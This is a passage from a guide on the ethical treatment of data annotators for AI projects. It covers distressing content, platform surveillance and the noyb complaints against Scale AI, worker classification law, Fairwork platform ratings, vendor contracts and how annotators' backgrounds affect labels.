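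In the survey by Spence and colleagues, distress rose with the frequency of exposure, which gives some support to limits on exposure but does not identify a safe number of hours. Counselling helps many people who already have PTSD, but a single session after a bad day is a poor substitute for ongoing treatment. Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) reviewed trials of one-off debriefing after traumatic events and found no evidence that it prevented PTSD.

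An opt-out prevents the exposure completely if people use it. The most dependable safeguard is to remove material that nobody needs to hear. If a speech recogniser can learn a dialect from 48 hours of ordinary conversation, there is little reason to include two hours of people describing assaults.

### Privacy and monitoring

The protocol should list each piece of information that the team, vendor or platform collects about an annotator, along with its purpose, who receives it and when they will delete it. Shmueli and colleagues rate the risk of exposing a worker's sensitive information as low for objective labelling, medium for subjective labelling and evaluation, and high for production. Platforms also reveal sensitive information. Mechanical Turk lets clients select workers by financial situation, political affiliation or marital status, so a client who uses one of these filters learns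 that detail about every worker who qualifies.

Releasing worker IDs is a common way to expose annotators' identities. A Mechanical Turk ID also identifies the person's account elsewhere on Amazon, so searching for it online can turn up product reviews and eventually a name. Gao and colleagues published a figure that ranked their workers by ID. The team can check for this risk by searching the web for a few of the IDs it plans to release.

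Monitoring software can harm the work as well as the worker. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) described a job on an AI training site that tracked mouse movement. A few seconds without moving the mouse lowered a worker's productivity score, and a score below 65% put the worker at risk of restricted access to tasks. Salomons began pushing the mouse around the desk while reading, and stopped accepting tasks that involved long texts or videos. Similar software would penalise a transcript verifier for listening carefully without moving the mouse.

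This is one person's account of an unnamed site, but it fits the interviews and Reddit posts in *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), in which workers in various sectors described using technical tricks to get around monitoring they could not inspect or control. A reviewer should be suspicious if activity scores are high but accuracy is poor, or if workers avoid the longest recordings.

Companies have a reason to check who is working for them. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* traced a black market in accounts for Outlier, Prolific and similar services, where pay depends on the country where the account holder is registered. An identity check at the start is therefore easy to defend, but each later check needs its own justification, especially if it scans the worker's face.

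### The complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026 the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, each on behalf of one Outlier worker. It filed two with Austria's regulator and one each with the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. No single regulator takes the lead because Scale AI has no principal place of business in the EU.

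The complaints make three allegations:

- **Tracking.** According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, Outlier subjects its workers to invasive tracking. The Dutch complaint includes a record of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, with connections to LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms. The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing, as EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) recounts. The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and a related EU rule generally requires consent for trackers that a site does not need in order to function.
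- **Identity checks.** Workers must repeatedly send identity documents and video of their faces to Persona, a verification company. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.
- **Unanswered requests.** Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and received no reply, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The GDPR normally allows one month.

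The number of trackers varies by source. Reuters found up to 19 in the complaints, while *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) gives 16, a figure from the research report behind the complaints. For that report, the research group DiPLab and the technical collective Reversing.Works drew on 35 interviews with European workers.

Scale AI calls the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. The company says it uses these tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay people accurately. It also says it does not sell contributors' personal data, and that contributors turn on its separate screen-recording tool themselves.

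Consent is a weaker defence than this suggests, because Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) gives a "legitimate interest" in reducing fraud as the legal basis for identity checks. Under the GDPR, a legitimate interest can justify many uses of data, but it is not one of the exceptions that allow biometric identification. The workers may have given explicit consent elsewhere, for instance on a Persona screen, so the policy alone does not settle whether they consented. The policy also discloses that the company shares personal information with advertising networks, but telling workers this does not mean they have consented to it.

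Scale AI states in an August 2026 notice that it does not rely on consent for screen recording, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). On monitored projects, the recording tool can capture the screen about once a minute, including other tabs and private notifications. Workers who refuse can stay on the platform but cannot do paid sessions on those projects. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture.

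noyb has asked the regulators to investigate and to consider fines. By early November 2026 none had ruled, and noyb's announcement gave no date for a decision. A team that plans to use any annotation platform can meanwhile repeat the Dutch worker's test: open an ordinary worker account, record the browser's network traffic for ten minutes and ask the vendor to explain every outside company on the list.

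### The right to stop

A worker should be able to skip any item or leave the project without giving a reason, losing pay for time already worked or getting a lower rating. Many projects promise the right to skip or leave but neglect to protect pay and ratings. A source at Scale AI told The Guardian that workers can stop tasks that make them uncomfortable. But according to interviews that Carrer reported, Outlier does not pay for time spent waiting for the next task, and workers compete to claim each one. Someone who gives up an upsetting task may therefore lose an hour's income waiting for another.

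Bonuses can have the same effect. A DiPLab researcher told Reuters that Outlier had offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even a worker who didn't sleep would have only 7.2 minutes per task, and each skipped item would make the bonus harder to earn. Shmueli and colleagues also warn that game-like rewards might encourage addictive behaviour, and that a platform may add them without the researcher's control. Mechanical Turk, for example, introduced a dashboard of daily goals.

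The skip button's records are the best test of whether verifiers feel free to skip clips. If the team's sample suggests that each verifier will come across 20 distressing clips, and nobody has skipped one after a week, the reviewer should ask the verifiers what they think would happen if they skipped one.

### Complaints

Salomons dealt only with an algorithm, never with a person at the company. A good protocol names a contact for complaints outside the worker's chain of command, sets a deadline for replies and lets workers complain in their own language. If a vendor employs the annotators, they also need a way to reach the client directly, since their complaint may be about the vendor. Disputes over rejected work should go through the same channel.

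Reviewers should read the platform's terms as well as the consent form. The Common Rule forbids consent language that makes subjects give up their legal rights. But one crowdwork platform that Google used required workers to waive collective legal action, according to reporting cited by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation. A project whose consent form follows the rule could still hire workers through a platform with such a clause.

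If a complaints desk has received no complaints, workers may be happy, or nobody may be checking the inbox. The reviewer can send a test message and see how long a reply takes.

### Later uses of the data

Annotators should know whether the team will publish their work, sell it or use it to train other models. If the research collects identifiable information, the Common Rule requires the consent form to state whether the team might strip out the identifiers and reuse the data without asking again. The form should also give the last date on which a worker can withdraw, because it is hard to remove the influence of their data from a model that has already been trained on it.

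A worker learns almost nothing from a stated purpose such as "improving our services". Scale AI reserves the right to use several kinds of contributor information to develop and test its own and its customers' products. It also told Reuters that it does not train customers' models on contributors' personal data. The two statements may be compatible, but a worker would need to know how the company distinguishes personal data from the work itself.

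The data a worker supplies may belong partly to someone else. According to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, OpenAI has asked contractors, through a partner company, to upload real files from past and current jobs. A worker can agree to share a spreadsheet but cannot waive an employer's confidentiality or the privacy of the customers listed in it. The protocol should specify who checks such files and what happens to any that the worker had no right to share.

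### How AI companies review their own projects

Companies have published little about these reviews, and some of the fullest descriptions are several years old. Jackman and Kanerva (2015), in *Evolving the IRB*, described the process at Facebook, where they worked. A manager looked at each research proposal and could refer sensitive ones to a group from several departments. The group considered the benefits, the possible harms, what people would expect and how the company would protect their information. Facebook designed this process mainly for research on its users, not for annotators.

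DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has an internal ethics committee for research on human behaviour and a set of rules for data enrichment. In *Best practices for data enrichment* (2022), it told its researchers to pay above the local living wage, run a pilot, choose suitable workers, give them tested instructions and keep in regular contact. These rules cover wages, which an IRB may ignore, but none of their five headings deals with distressing material.

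Anthropic hired people to provoke harmful answers from its models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) reports that the company warned these workers about the content, encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk, paid them for their time instead of by quota, and surveyed their well-being. These safeguards are close to what a good review would ask for, but the people who ran the project also chose them and reported on them.

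*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. It found that practitioners had become more aware of ethical problems but often lacked the training and organisational support to act on them. Attempts to involve annotators and other outsiders frequently ran into difficulties. The review excluded studies whose only participants were crowdworkers, so it mostly reflects developers' perspectives.

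An internal reviewer can never be as independent as a board with outside members. A company can make the reviewer more independent by choosing someone who does not report to the project's manager, letting that person stop the work, and recording each decision in writing.

### A protocol for the 50 hours

Suppose a team wants to use recorded calls to a city's advice line to build a speech recogniser for the local dialect. The team has played 300 clips from different calls and found three distressing ones, or 1%. At that rate, 18,000 clips would include about 180 distressing ones, or 18 for each verifier, though they will probably come in clusters.

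| Item | What the team commits to | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Verifiers learn the university's name, the purpose and the kinds of distressing call, in their own language. Anyone who declines these calls gets other recordings at the same rate | A verifier reports content that the notice did not mention |
| Harmful material | The team removes calls about violence or death where it can find them. Verifiers see the machine transcript first and listen for at most three hours a day. They can see an outside counsellor in paid time | Verifiers say that they have no time for counselling |
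| Verifiers' privacy | The team checks identity once and records corrections and working time. It does not record screens, faces or mouse movements | The network test finds an advertising tracker |
| Right to stop | A skip button needs no reason, costs no pay and does not affect ratings | Nobody skips any clip |
| Complaints | A named person outside the project replies within three working days | A test message gets no answer |
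| Later uses | The team releases corrected transcripts only after removing callers' personal details, and nothing about individual verifiers. Verifiers can withdraw their corrections until training starts | Someone proposes a use that the form does not cover |

The three-hour limit is a judgment, because the research does not supply a number.

The callers need protection too. They may mention debts, diagnoses or a violent partner, and removing their names from the transcript afterwards does not stop a verifier from hearing those names. The team should first check that the callers agreed to let strangers listen. It can then mute names, addresses and account numbers before verification starts, and stream the clips so that verifiers cannot keep copies. However, muting means the recogniser will learn less about local place names.

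The dialect makes this harder because the people best able to correct the transcripts come from the same area as the callers and may recognise a neighbour's voice. The team can give each verifier calls from another district and tell them to skip any caller they think they know. Verifiers should promise confidentiality, but the agreement must leave them free to talk to the counsellor, a regulator or the ethics board.

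A verifier may also hear that someone is in danger. The protocol should name a person at the advice line who will take such reports the same day, so that the verifier does not have to decide alone whether to call the police.

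## Recruiting the workforce and checking the vendor

A team can guarantee that verifiers won't lose pay for skipping a distressing clip only if it controls their pay or has a contract with the company that does. Whether it meets either condition depends mostly on how it recruits them.

### Six ways to find annotators

| Route | Who it reaches | Who controls pay | What the client can see | Typical failure |
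|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open crowd platform, such as Clickworker or Microworkers | Anyone who registers, often worldwide | Usually the client, task by task | Answers, worker codes and times | The client rejects good work and the worker gets nothing |
| Research-participant platform, such as Prolific | People who have signed up for studies and answered screening questions | The client, within the platform's rules | Answers and screening data | Too few people from a small group, such as speakers of one dialect |
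| Managed vendor, such as Sama | Staff or contractors whom the vendor recruits and trains | The vendor | Finished data and an invoice | Low wages or subcontracting that the client never learns about |
| Marketplace for professionals, such as Upwork or Mercor | People with degrees, licences or trade skills | The client and the freelancer, or the marketplace | Profiles and claimed credentials | Unpaid tests, and credentials that nobody checks |
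| Students and colleagues | People the team already knows | The team or its university | Nearly everything | People agree because the person asking grades or supervises them |
| Community group or volunteers | People with a stake in the result | The team and the group, if there is any pay | Whatever the group shares | Free labour ends up in a product that somebody sells |

Open crowd platforms are fast, but they leave workers with most of the risk. Clients on Amazon Mechanical Turk owed nothing until they accepted the finished work. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists recurring problems that include mass rejections of completed work, suspensions by faulty algorithms and bans on workers who shared an internet address with a relative. Kauffman was lead organiser of Turkopticon, an advocacy group run by Mechanical Turk workers. Clients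 had problems too. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which researchers in Switzerland found that up to 46% of the platform's workers were using AI models to do their tasks. If a verifier runs the audio through a second speech recogniser, the team gets a comparison of two machine transcripts instead of the human check it paid for.

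Research-participant platforms suit short tasks that need opinions from particular kinds of people. Vendors make sense when the work is large, lasts for months or has to happen in a secure office.

Demand for AI training work has been moving towards professionals. Scale AI began with contractors who labelled text and images, and later recruited better-paid people with doctorates or nursing degrees, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). OpenAI relied increasingly on newer suppliers such as Mercor, which used to help technology companies recruit staff and now finds experts for AI developers.

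Students and colleagues are the easiest annotators to supervise, but they are the least free to refuse. Someone other than their teacher or manager should recruit them, and the teacher should not learn who declined. Students and colleagues who take part should get the same pay as outsiders.

On its website, the translation company Translated used to encourage recent graduates to gain experience by volunteering. It removed the passage after Fairwork pointed out that readers could take it as an invitation to work for nothing. Unpaid help is easier to defend if the volunteers' community will own or use the result, as when speakers of a dialect build a free dictation tool for themselves. If the team pays a community group instead of individuals, it should ask how much of the money the verifiers will receive.

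For ten verifiers who must know a local dialect, hiring directly is probably best, with a community group helping to spread the word. Hiring in the second country is harder because the university may be unable to legally employ anyone there. It might then need a vendor, or a company that acts as the legal employer on its behalf, and would have to check whichever it used as described below.

### Mechanical Turk's closure

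Amazon Mechanical Turk was the default platform for academic annotation for two decades. In the summer of 2026, its *Participation Agreement* carried a notice that the service would stop taking new customers on 30 July, with no change for existing users. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that two related Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, closed to new customers on the same day. Less than a month later, Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would close permanently on 30 September.

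Existing clients had 35 days to find an alternative, and workers had at most that long to replace their income. According to Kauffman, only a fraction of the workers saw the banner on the site, and many found out from one another before Amazon's email arrived two days later.

A researcher repeating an older study can therefore no longer count on recruiting from the same pool of workers. A team using any platform should keep its own copies of the instructions and results, pay what it owes promptly, and have another way to recruit workers in mind.

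Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific were all recruiting people to train models when Amazon made its announcement, but their terms may soon change. *Cloudwork Ratings 2025* (Fairwork, 2025) reports 56 changes that eight platforms made to their rules and practices in under two years. For example, Prolific started paying people for screening assessments, and Remotasks, which Scale AI runs, promised workers 30 days' notice of contract changes. The team should save a dated copy of the workers' terms on the day it signs up.

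### Employee or contractor

Suppose a platform pays $60 for a batch of transcripts that takes a verifier ten hours to correct. If the verifier is an employee and the minimum wage is $10 an hour, the employer owes another $40. If the verifier is an independent contractor, $6 an hour is usually legal, on the assumption that a contractor can negotiate a better price or decline the work.

To decide whether a worker is an employee, courts in many countries look at who in practice sets the hours and the price, who supplies the tools, and who can discipline the worker, even if the contract calls that worker a contractor. Any customer might tell a verifier what a correct transcript looks like, but fixing the verifier's shifts, tracking activity and suspending people who work too slowly look much more like employment. This is awkward for data companies, which often supervise workers closely to keep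 quality up.

California law makes it especially difficult for data-labelling vendors to classify annotators as independent contractors. Outside a list of exempt occupations, a worker counts as an employee unless the hirer proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. A company that sells labelled data would struggle to prove that annotation is outside its usual business.

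### Lawsuits in the United States

Steve McKinney, a former worker, sued Scale AI in San Francisco for misclassifying its workers as contractors. He alleged that the company's Outlier division promised $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce or deny payment when projects ran over a time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Scale AI agreed to a $12.5 million class settlement, according to the law firm King & Siegel's commentary, *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. A settlement is not a ruling, so it does not establish that the workers were employees, and other companies can still argue that theirs are contractors.

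McKinney's lawyers brought a similar class action in California against Surge AI, a smaller rival. According to Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, the complaint alleges that Surge tightly controls how and when its contractors work and does not pay them for the extensive training and testing required before they can start a project.

Employee status does not guarantee correct pay either. Chloe Agape joined Scale AI as a contractor, became an hourly employee and then moved to a salary. In May 2025, Agape sued the company and its contracting firm, HireArt, for wage theft. The federal Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale AI the same day, according to Gazetteer SF. Employees at least have a clear claim to the minimum wage. Contractors must first get a court or an agency to recognise them as employees, which usually means bringing a case after the work is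 over. This is true even in California, where the company bears the burden of proof.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, makes that first step easier. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law must presume that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. National law and practice, along with EU case law, determine what counts as direction and control. The presumption does not have to apply in tax, criminal or social security cases. For people already working on 2 December 2026, it covers only the period from that date.

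The directive applies to work that people do inside the EU, online or in person, wherever the platform has its headquarters. It covers someone in Italy who grades chatbot answers for a Californian company, but not someone in Kenya who does the same job for a company in Berlin. Workers who contract with an intermediary must get the same protection as those who contract directly with the platform. This matters for platforms like Microsoft's UHRS, where workers have to register through an outside vendor.

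Some of the rules also protect genuine contractors. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and on what grounds those systems can refuse payment. Only a human may suspend or close an account. If a platform refuses to pay for a piece of work, it must give written reasons. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state, or identify workers by comparing their biometric data with a database.

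Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and most missed the deadline. On the eve of the deadline, Lena Simet and Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch counted three countries that had adopted the necessary laws and eight, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, also note that France's labour minister had said the country would be late. Two days later, four countries had adopted the laws: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, adds that Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Unions warn that some countries plan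 to use the change to weaken their existing labour laws, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so until a country passes its own law, a worker there generally cannot use the directive against a private company. Of the four countries where Outlier workers filed their privacy complaints, only Italy met the deadline. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that miss the deadline, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for passing a law on whistleblowers late.

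### ILO Convention 193

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. On 12 June 2026 its annual conference adopted the first global treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the United States and New Zealand voted against the treaty and the United Kingdom abstained.

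The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention 193, covers both online and local work and applies to workers whatever their employment status. A government may exclude limited categories of platform or worker if there are substantial special problems, but it has to explain why and report on any steps to include them later. The convention's definition of a platform requires automated decision-making, so a small vendor whose managers hand out transcripts by email would fall outside it. The same vendor would also fall outside the EU directive if it had no automated monitoring.

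The treaty treats employees and contractors differently on pay. Governments must make sure that all platform workers receive what they are owed on time and in full, with clear information about deductions. But only employees are entitled to the minimum wage and to compensation for expenses. For everyone else, a government must "give consideration" to extending such measures, and it could still decide against them. Human Rights Watch calls the treaty a turning point, while Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* says workers could still lose protection because of how they are classified. The treaty's text supports the second view on wages. It requires governments to ensure correct classification, based mainly on the facts of the work and the pay, but as Eurofound (2026) points out, it neither imposes a particular status nor prohibits self-employment.

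The rules on algorithms require platforms to tell people, before they start work, about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them and how those systems affect their conditions or access to work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them, and for a review if the platform withholds money or closes an account. Platforms must involve humans appropriately in both the explanation and the review. When there is a chain of companies between the platform and the worker, governments must decide what each company is responsible for.

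The Convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect twelve months after the ILO registers the second ratification. It could not have come into force before June 2027. A team that hires in 2026 can use the Convention as a model for its own contract, but its verifiers cannot yet rely on it. The negotiators also ran out of time for a companion document with detailed guidance.

### The case for contract work

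Data companies have a serious argument for hiring contractors. Their clients' needs vary, and a project may need 500 Portuguese speakers for three weeks and then none. If companies had to employ all of them, they would probably hire fewer people, for fixed shifts, in places where they already had an office. Many people who want this work could not take such a job. Kauffman started on Mechanical Turk in 2015 after a serious illness, when remote jobs were rare. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, went full time in 2012 to be able to care for a son with special needs, and still describes the work as meaningful income with flexible hours. Scale AI emphasises that its contributors can decline tasks without affecting their ratings.

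Kauffman and Pawloski also spent years campaigning against the terms of that work. Kauffman argues that workers did not freely choose the low pay, because they had no real alternative. In Fairwork's survey, 58% of workers said online platform work was their main source of income, so fewer than half were earning pocket money in their spare time.

The workers' demands are mostly compatible with flexible hours. Turkopticon began as a browser plug-in for rating clients and grew into a workers' organisation. Irani traces this development from 2009 to 2024 in *Turkopticon*. Its organisers took complaints about rejections and suspensions to Amazon and proposed solutions, and Kauffman now wants a federal law that protects data workers. Kenya's Data Labelers Association asks for better mental health services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Verifiers could still work at midnight or take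 a month off if these demands were met.

The minimum wage is the harder point, because a company that guarantees an hourly minimum has to know how many hours people work and may want to monitor them to find out. That is a reason to agree on a fair way to count hours. A client can promise contractors a minimum rate whatever their legal status, and the team should do so for the 50 hours of recordings.

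### Fairwork's ratings

Fairwork scores platforms on five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each is worth two points, and a platform can earn the second only if it has the first. For pay, the first point requires a guarantee that workers are paid on time and for all completed work. The second requires that they earn at least the local minimum wage after costs such as platform fees. If a platform uses piece rates, the "vast majority" of workers must reach that level, and workers must see a reasonable time estimate for a task before they accept it.

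| Score out of 10 | Platforms in the 2025 ratings | Minimum-wage point |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | ComeUp, Elharefa, Translated | All three |
| 7 | Creative Words, Terawork | Terawork only |
| 5 | Prolific | No |
| 4 | SoyFreelancer | No |
| 3 | Appen | No |
| 2 | Fiverr, Remotasks | No |
| 1 | Clickworker, PeoplePerHour, Upwork | No |
| 0 | Freelancer, Mechanical Turk, Microworkers | No |

Of the 4 platforms out of 16 that people often describe as paying at least the minimum wage, only Translated showed that most of its workers earn above their local minimum. The other three had adopted policies after talking to Fairwork. Terawork, for instance, lets workers report clients who offer too little. Such policies may work well, but they don't show what workers earned. The evidence also doesn't establish that the remaining 12 platforms pay less than the minimum.

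Some of the other twelve platforms may not underpay. Fairwork gives a point only when it finds clear evidence that a platform meets the standard, so a missing point can mean either that the platform fell short or that the evidence was insufficient. Appen supplied evidence of a minimum-wage policy but got no credit for it because it had not earned the first point for pay.

Fairwork surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries between February 2024 and January 2025, and also drew on public documents and evidence from managers. It aimed for up to 70 workers on each global platform and at least 30 on each regional one. These samples are large enough to uncover common problems, but Fairwork did not design them to be representative, so they cannot give a reliable average wage. Of the respondents, 31% had at some point not received payment for work, and 40% did not know that they could appeal against a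 platform's decisions.

Fairwork's scores can miss problems that workers face. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, rose from 1 to 8 after making 14 changes to its terms, including a dispute process and a right to redo rejected work. In the same publication, a worker whom Fairwork calls Mahmoud says clients on Elharefa and other platforms sometimes disappear without paying, and that Elharefa has no effective way to resolve disputes. He may be describing the time before the changes, but Fairwork itself says someone now has to check whether the new rules help workers in practice.

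Scale AI objected that the evaluation was "overly subjective in key areas" and did not reflect the full extent of its progress at Remotasks. It is right that the scoring can miss partial progress, because the first contract point has five conditions and a platform that meets four of them scores the same as one that meets none. This makes the scoring strict, but does not show that it is subjective.

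The ratings are most useful for ruling platforms out and for deciding what to ask. Fairwork invites charities to pledge to use only platforms that score at least 7, or others that comply with its principles. The five platforms that reached 7 in 2025 mainly sell freelance services or translation. Among the platforms Fairwork names as suppliers of AI data work, Prolific scored 5, while Appen, Clickworker, Fiverr, Freelancer, Mechanical Turk and Upwork scored 3 or less. Appen received a 4 in a separate Fairwork evaluation that year. A client will often learn more from an evaluation of a single supplier than from the league table, and Fairwork published another of these in 2026, on Tinkogroup.

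### What to ask a vendor

Fairwork assesses platforms, while the Partnership on AI's sourcing guidance is for the clients who buy the work. The guidance's five headings, which range from pay above the local living wage to regular contact with workers, are the same as those in the rules DeepMind developed with the Partnership. A client who hires workers directly can do all of this alone, but one who uses a vendor has to ask the vendor about each item and then write it into the contract.

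1. Who will do the work, in which countries, and are they employees? Ask for a blank copy of the contract they sign.
2. What does a worker receive for each hour of work, after fees? Ask for hours and payments from a recent project, with codes in place of names.
3. Which companies stand between the vendor and the worker?
4. What happens to a worker's pay if the client or the vendor rejects the work?
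5. When do workers get their money, and do they have to wait until the client has paid?
6. Which tests, training and waiting time are unpaid?
7. Who can suspend a worker, and how many suspended workers won an appeal last year?
8. How many workers used the counselling service in the last three months, and did they go in paid time?

Good answers include numbers and documents. "We comply with all local laws" is a poor answer to the second question, because a vendor whose workers are all contractors can truthfully say this whatever it pays them. If the material is distressing, a counselling service that nobody uses is also a bad sign. Sama's staff were entitled to counselling but said they could seldom use it.

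The price can also help show whether a vendor's wage promise is realistic. Suppose a vendor offers to correct all 50 hours of audio for $3,000 and promises its workers at least $12 an hour. If a pilot shows that each hour of audio takes four hours to correct, the job needs 200 hours of work, and the fee comes to $15 per hour worked. Wages at $12 an hour would total $2,400, leaving $600 for recruitment, management, payroll taxes and profit. That may be enough for an efficient vendor. At a price of $2,000, the vendor couldn't keep its promise without losing money, and the team would share the blame for accepting that price.

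### Contract clauses

A lawyer has to fit the wording to each country, but the main clauses can be short.

- **Pay floor.** "The Supplier shall ensure that every worker receives at least [amount] for each hour spent on the project, including training, tests and reading instructions, after all fees. If piece rates produce less, the Supplier shall pay the difference within 14 days."
- **Subcontracting.** "The Supplier shall not pass any of the work to another company or person without the Client's written consent, and shall hold every approved subcontractor to these same terms."
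- **Rejected work.** "If the Client rejects work, the Supplier shall correct it at its own expense and shall not reduce the worker's pay."
- **Records.** "Each month the Supplier shall give the Client the hours and payments of every worker, under a code."
- **Access to workers.** "The Client may speak to workers in confidence. No confidentiality agreement shall prevent this, and the Supplier shall not penalise anyone for taking part."

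The contract also needs a remedy for underpayment. It is better to require back pay first and to allow cancellation if the vendor refuses or underpays again, because the underpaid workers would lose their jobs if the client cancelled. The client's lawyer may worry that setting wages makes the client a joint employer of the vendor's staff. The contract should still set a wage floor, but the clause needs careful drafting and should leave schedules and discipline to the vendor.

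### Checking the answers with workers

The team should choose which workers to interview, talk to them without the vendor in the room, and pay them for their time. If a vendor has 60 people on a project and underpays ten of them, a client who interviews 12 at random has about a 91% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the vendor picks the 12, the client may well meet none. With only ten verifiers, the team can speak to all of them.

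Some of the methods Fairwork used in its survey are worth copying. Fairwork recruited most respondents through the platforms' own interfaces, as any client could, and some through workers' forums. On one platform, managers helped circulate the invitations, so Fairwork collected more responses than it needed to prevent them from knowing whose answers it had used. It also required respondents to have at least a month's experience on the platform, because someone who joined last week would not yet have experienced a late payment.

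Factual questions work better than asking workers whether they feel fairly treated. The team can ask how much money they received last month and from which company, how many hours the work took, including the time before the first task, and whether anyone has told them what to say to the team. It can then compare the replies with the vendor's monthly records. It can also count the accounts that have submitted corrections. If there are 14 and the vendor reports paying ten people, someone has probably passed work on or shared a login.

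A vendor whose records show $12 an hour and a verifier who reports $8 may both be right if a payment service takes a fee, the vendor leaves training time out of its hours, or an undisclosed subcontractor keeps a share. With the verifier's permission, the team can trace one month's payment from its own invoice to the verifier's bank account to find the source of the $4 difference.

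## Choosing annotators by background

A team that has found a decent vendor still has to tell it whom to recruit. Annotators' age, gender, ethnicity or country can determine which label they choose in some tasks, but it makes little difference in many others, and there the team has no good reason to ask about it.

### When background should guide recruitment

If the team can check an answer, it should recruit people who will get it right. The listener's age doesn't change which street a caller to the advice line named. The ten verifiers do need to know the dialect, but a short test measures that skill better than asking where they were born.

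Accuracy sometimes differs between groups. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, gave reading-comprehension questions to 459 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race. Those with graduate degrees did slightly better than those who had stopped at high school. But hiring only people with graduate degrees would still turn away many good readers and keep some poor ones. The link is also unreliable. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), neither education, political knowledge nor news habits predicted how closely crowdworkers' labels matched those of other human coders.

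Annotators' backgrounds matter more when the label records a judgment, such as whether a joke is offensive or a chatbot's reply is safe. These labels can't be checked against a reference answer, so the annotators' own views determine what counts as correct.

An annotator's country can matter for facts as well as judgments. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) pairs short questions with photographs in a set of test questions from six Asian countries and territories. One asks "Should I gift this?" beside a picture of a clock. The gift is harmless, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Another asks about packing an e-cigarette, which is illegal to bring into Singapore. Anyone can look up the e-cigarette law, but judging how much the clock would offend takes someone from the culture.

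Intuition is a poor guide to which groups of annotators will disagree. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), judgments of sexist tweets differed significantly by annotators' ethnicity and region, but not by their gender or age. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios, and their preferences were consistent across every recorded demographic group. Background may not affect answers even when the task is a matter of judgment, so a team should run a pilot to see whether groups differ before it pays for demographic quotas.

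### How the pool can change a label

Suppose the city's advice line adds a chatbot, and annotators judge whether its replies are safe to send. In group A, 20% of annotators call one blunt reply about debt unsafe, compared with 60% in group B.

If 80% of the annotators come from group A, the overall share who call the reply unsafe is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%. If the pool is split evenly between the two groups, the share is 40%. A team that blocks any reply that at least a third of annotators call unsafe would send this one in the first case and block it in the second, even though opinions within each group are the same.

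With a hundred annotators, majority voting gives a verdict of "safe" for both pools, and the final label doesn't show that most of group B disagreed. With five annotators drawn at random, the verdict depends partly on luck. Three or more will call the reply unsafe 14% of the time if the pool is mostly group A, 32% if it is evenly split, and 68% if everyone comes from group B.

### Early datasets: POPQUORN and DICES

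Two datasets from 2023 made such differences easier to study. Pei and Jurgens built one of them, POPQUORN, from 45,000 labels by 1,484 people across four language tasks. Black participants rated the same Reddit comments as more offensive than other groups did, and people over 60 rated them as more offensive than middle-aged people did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

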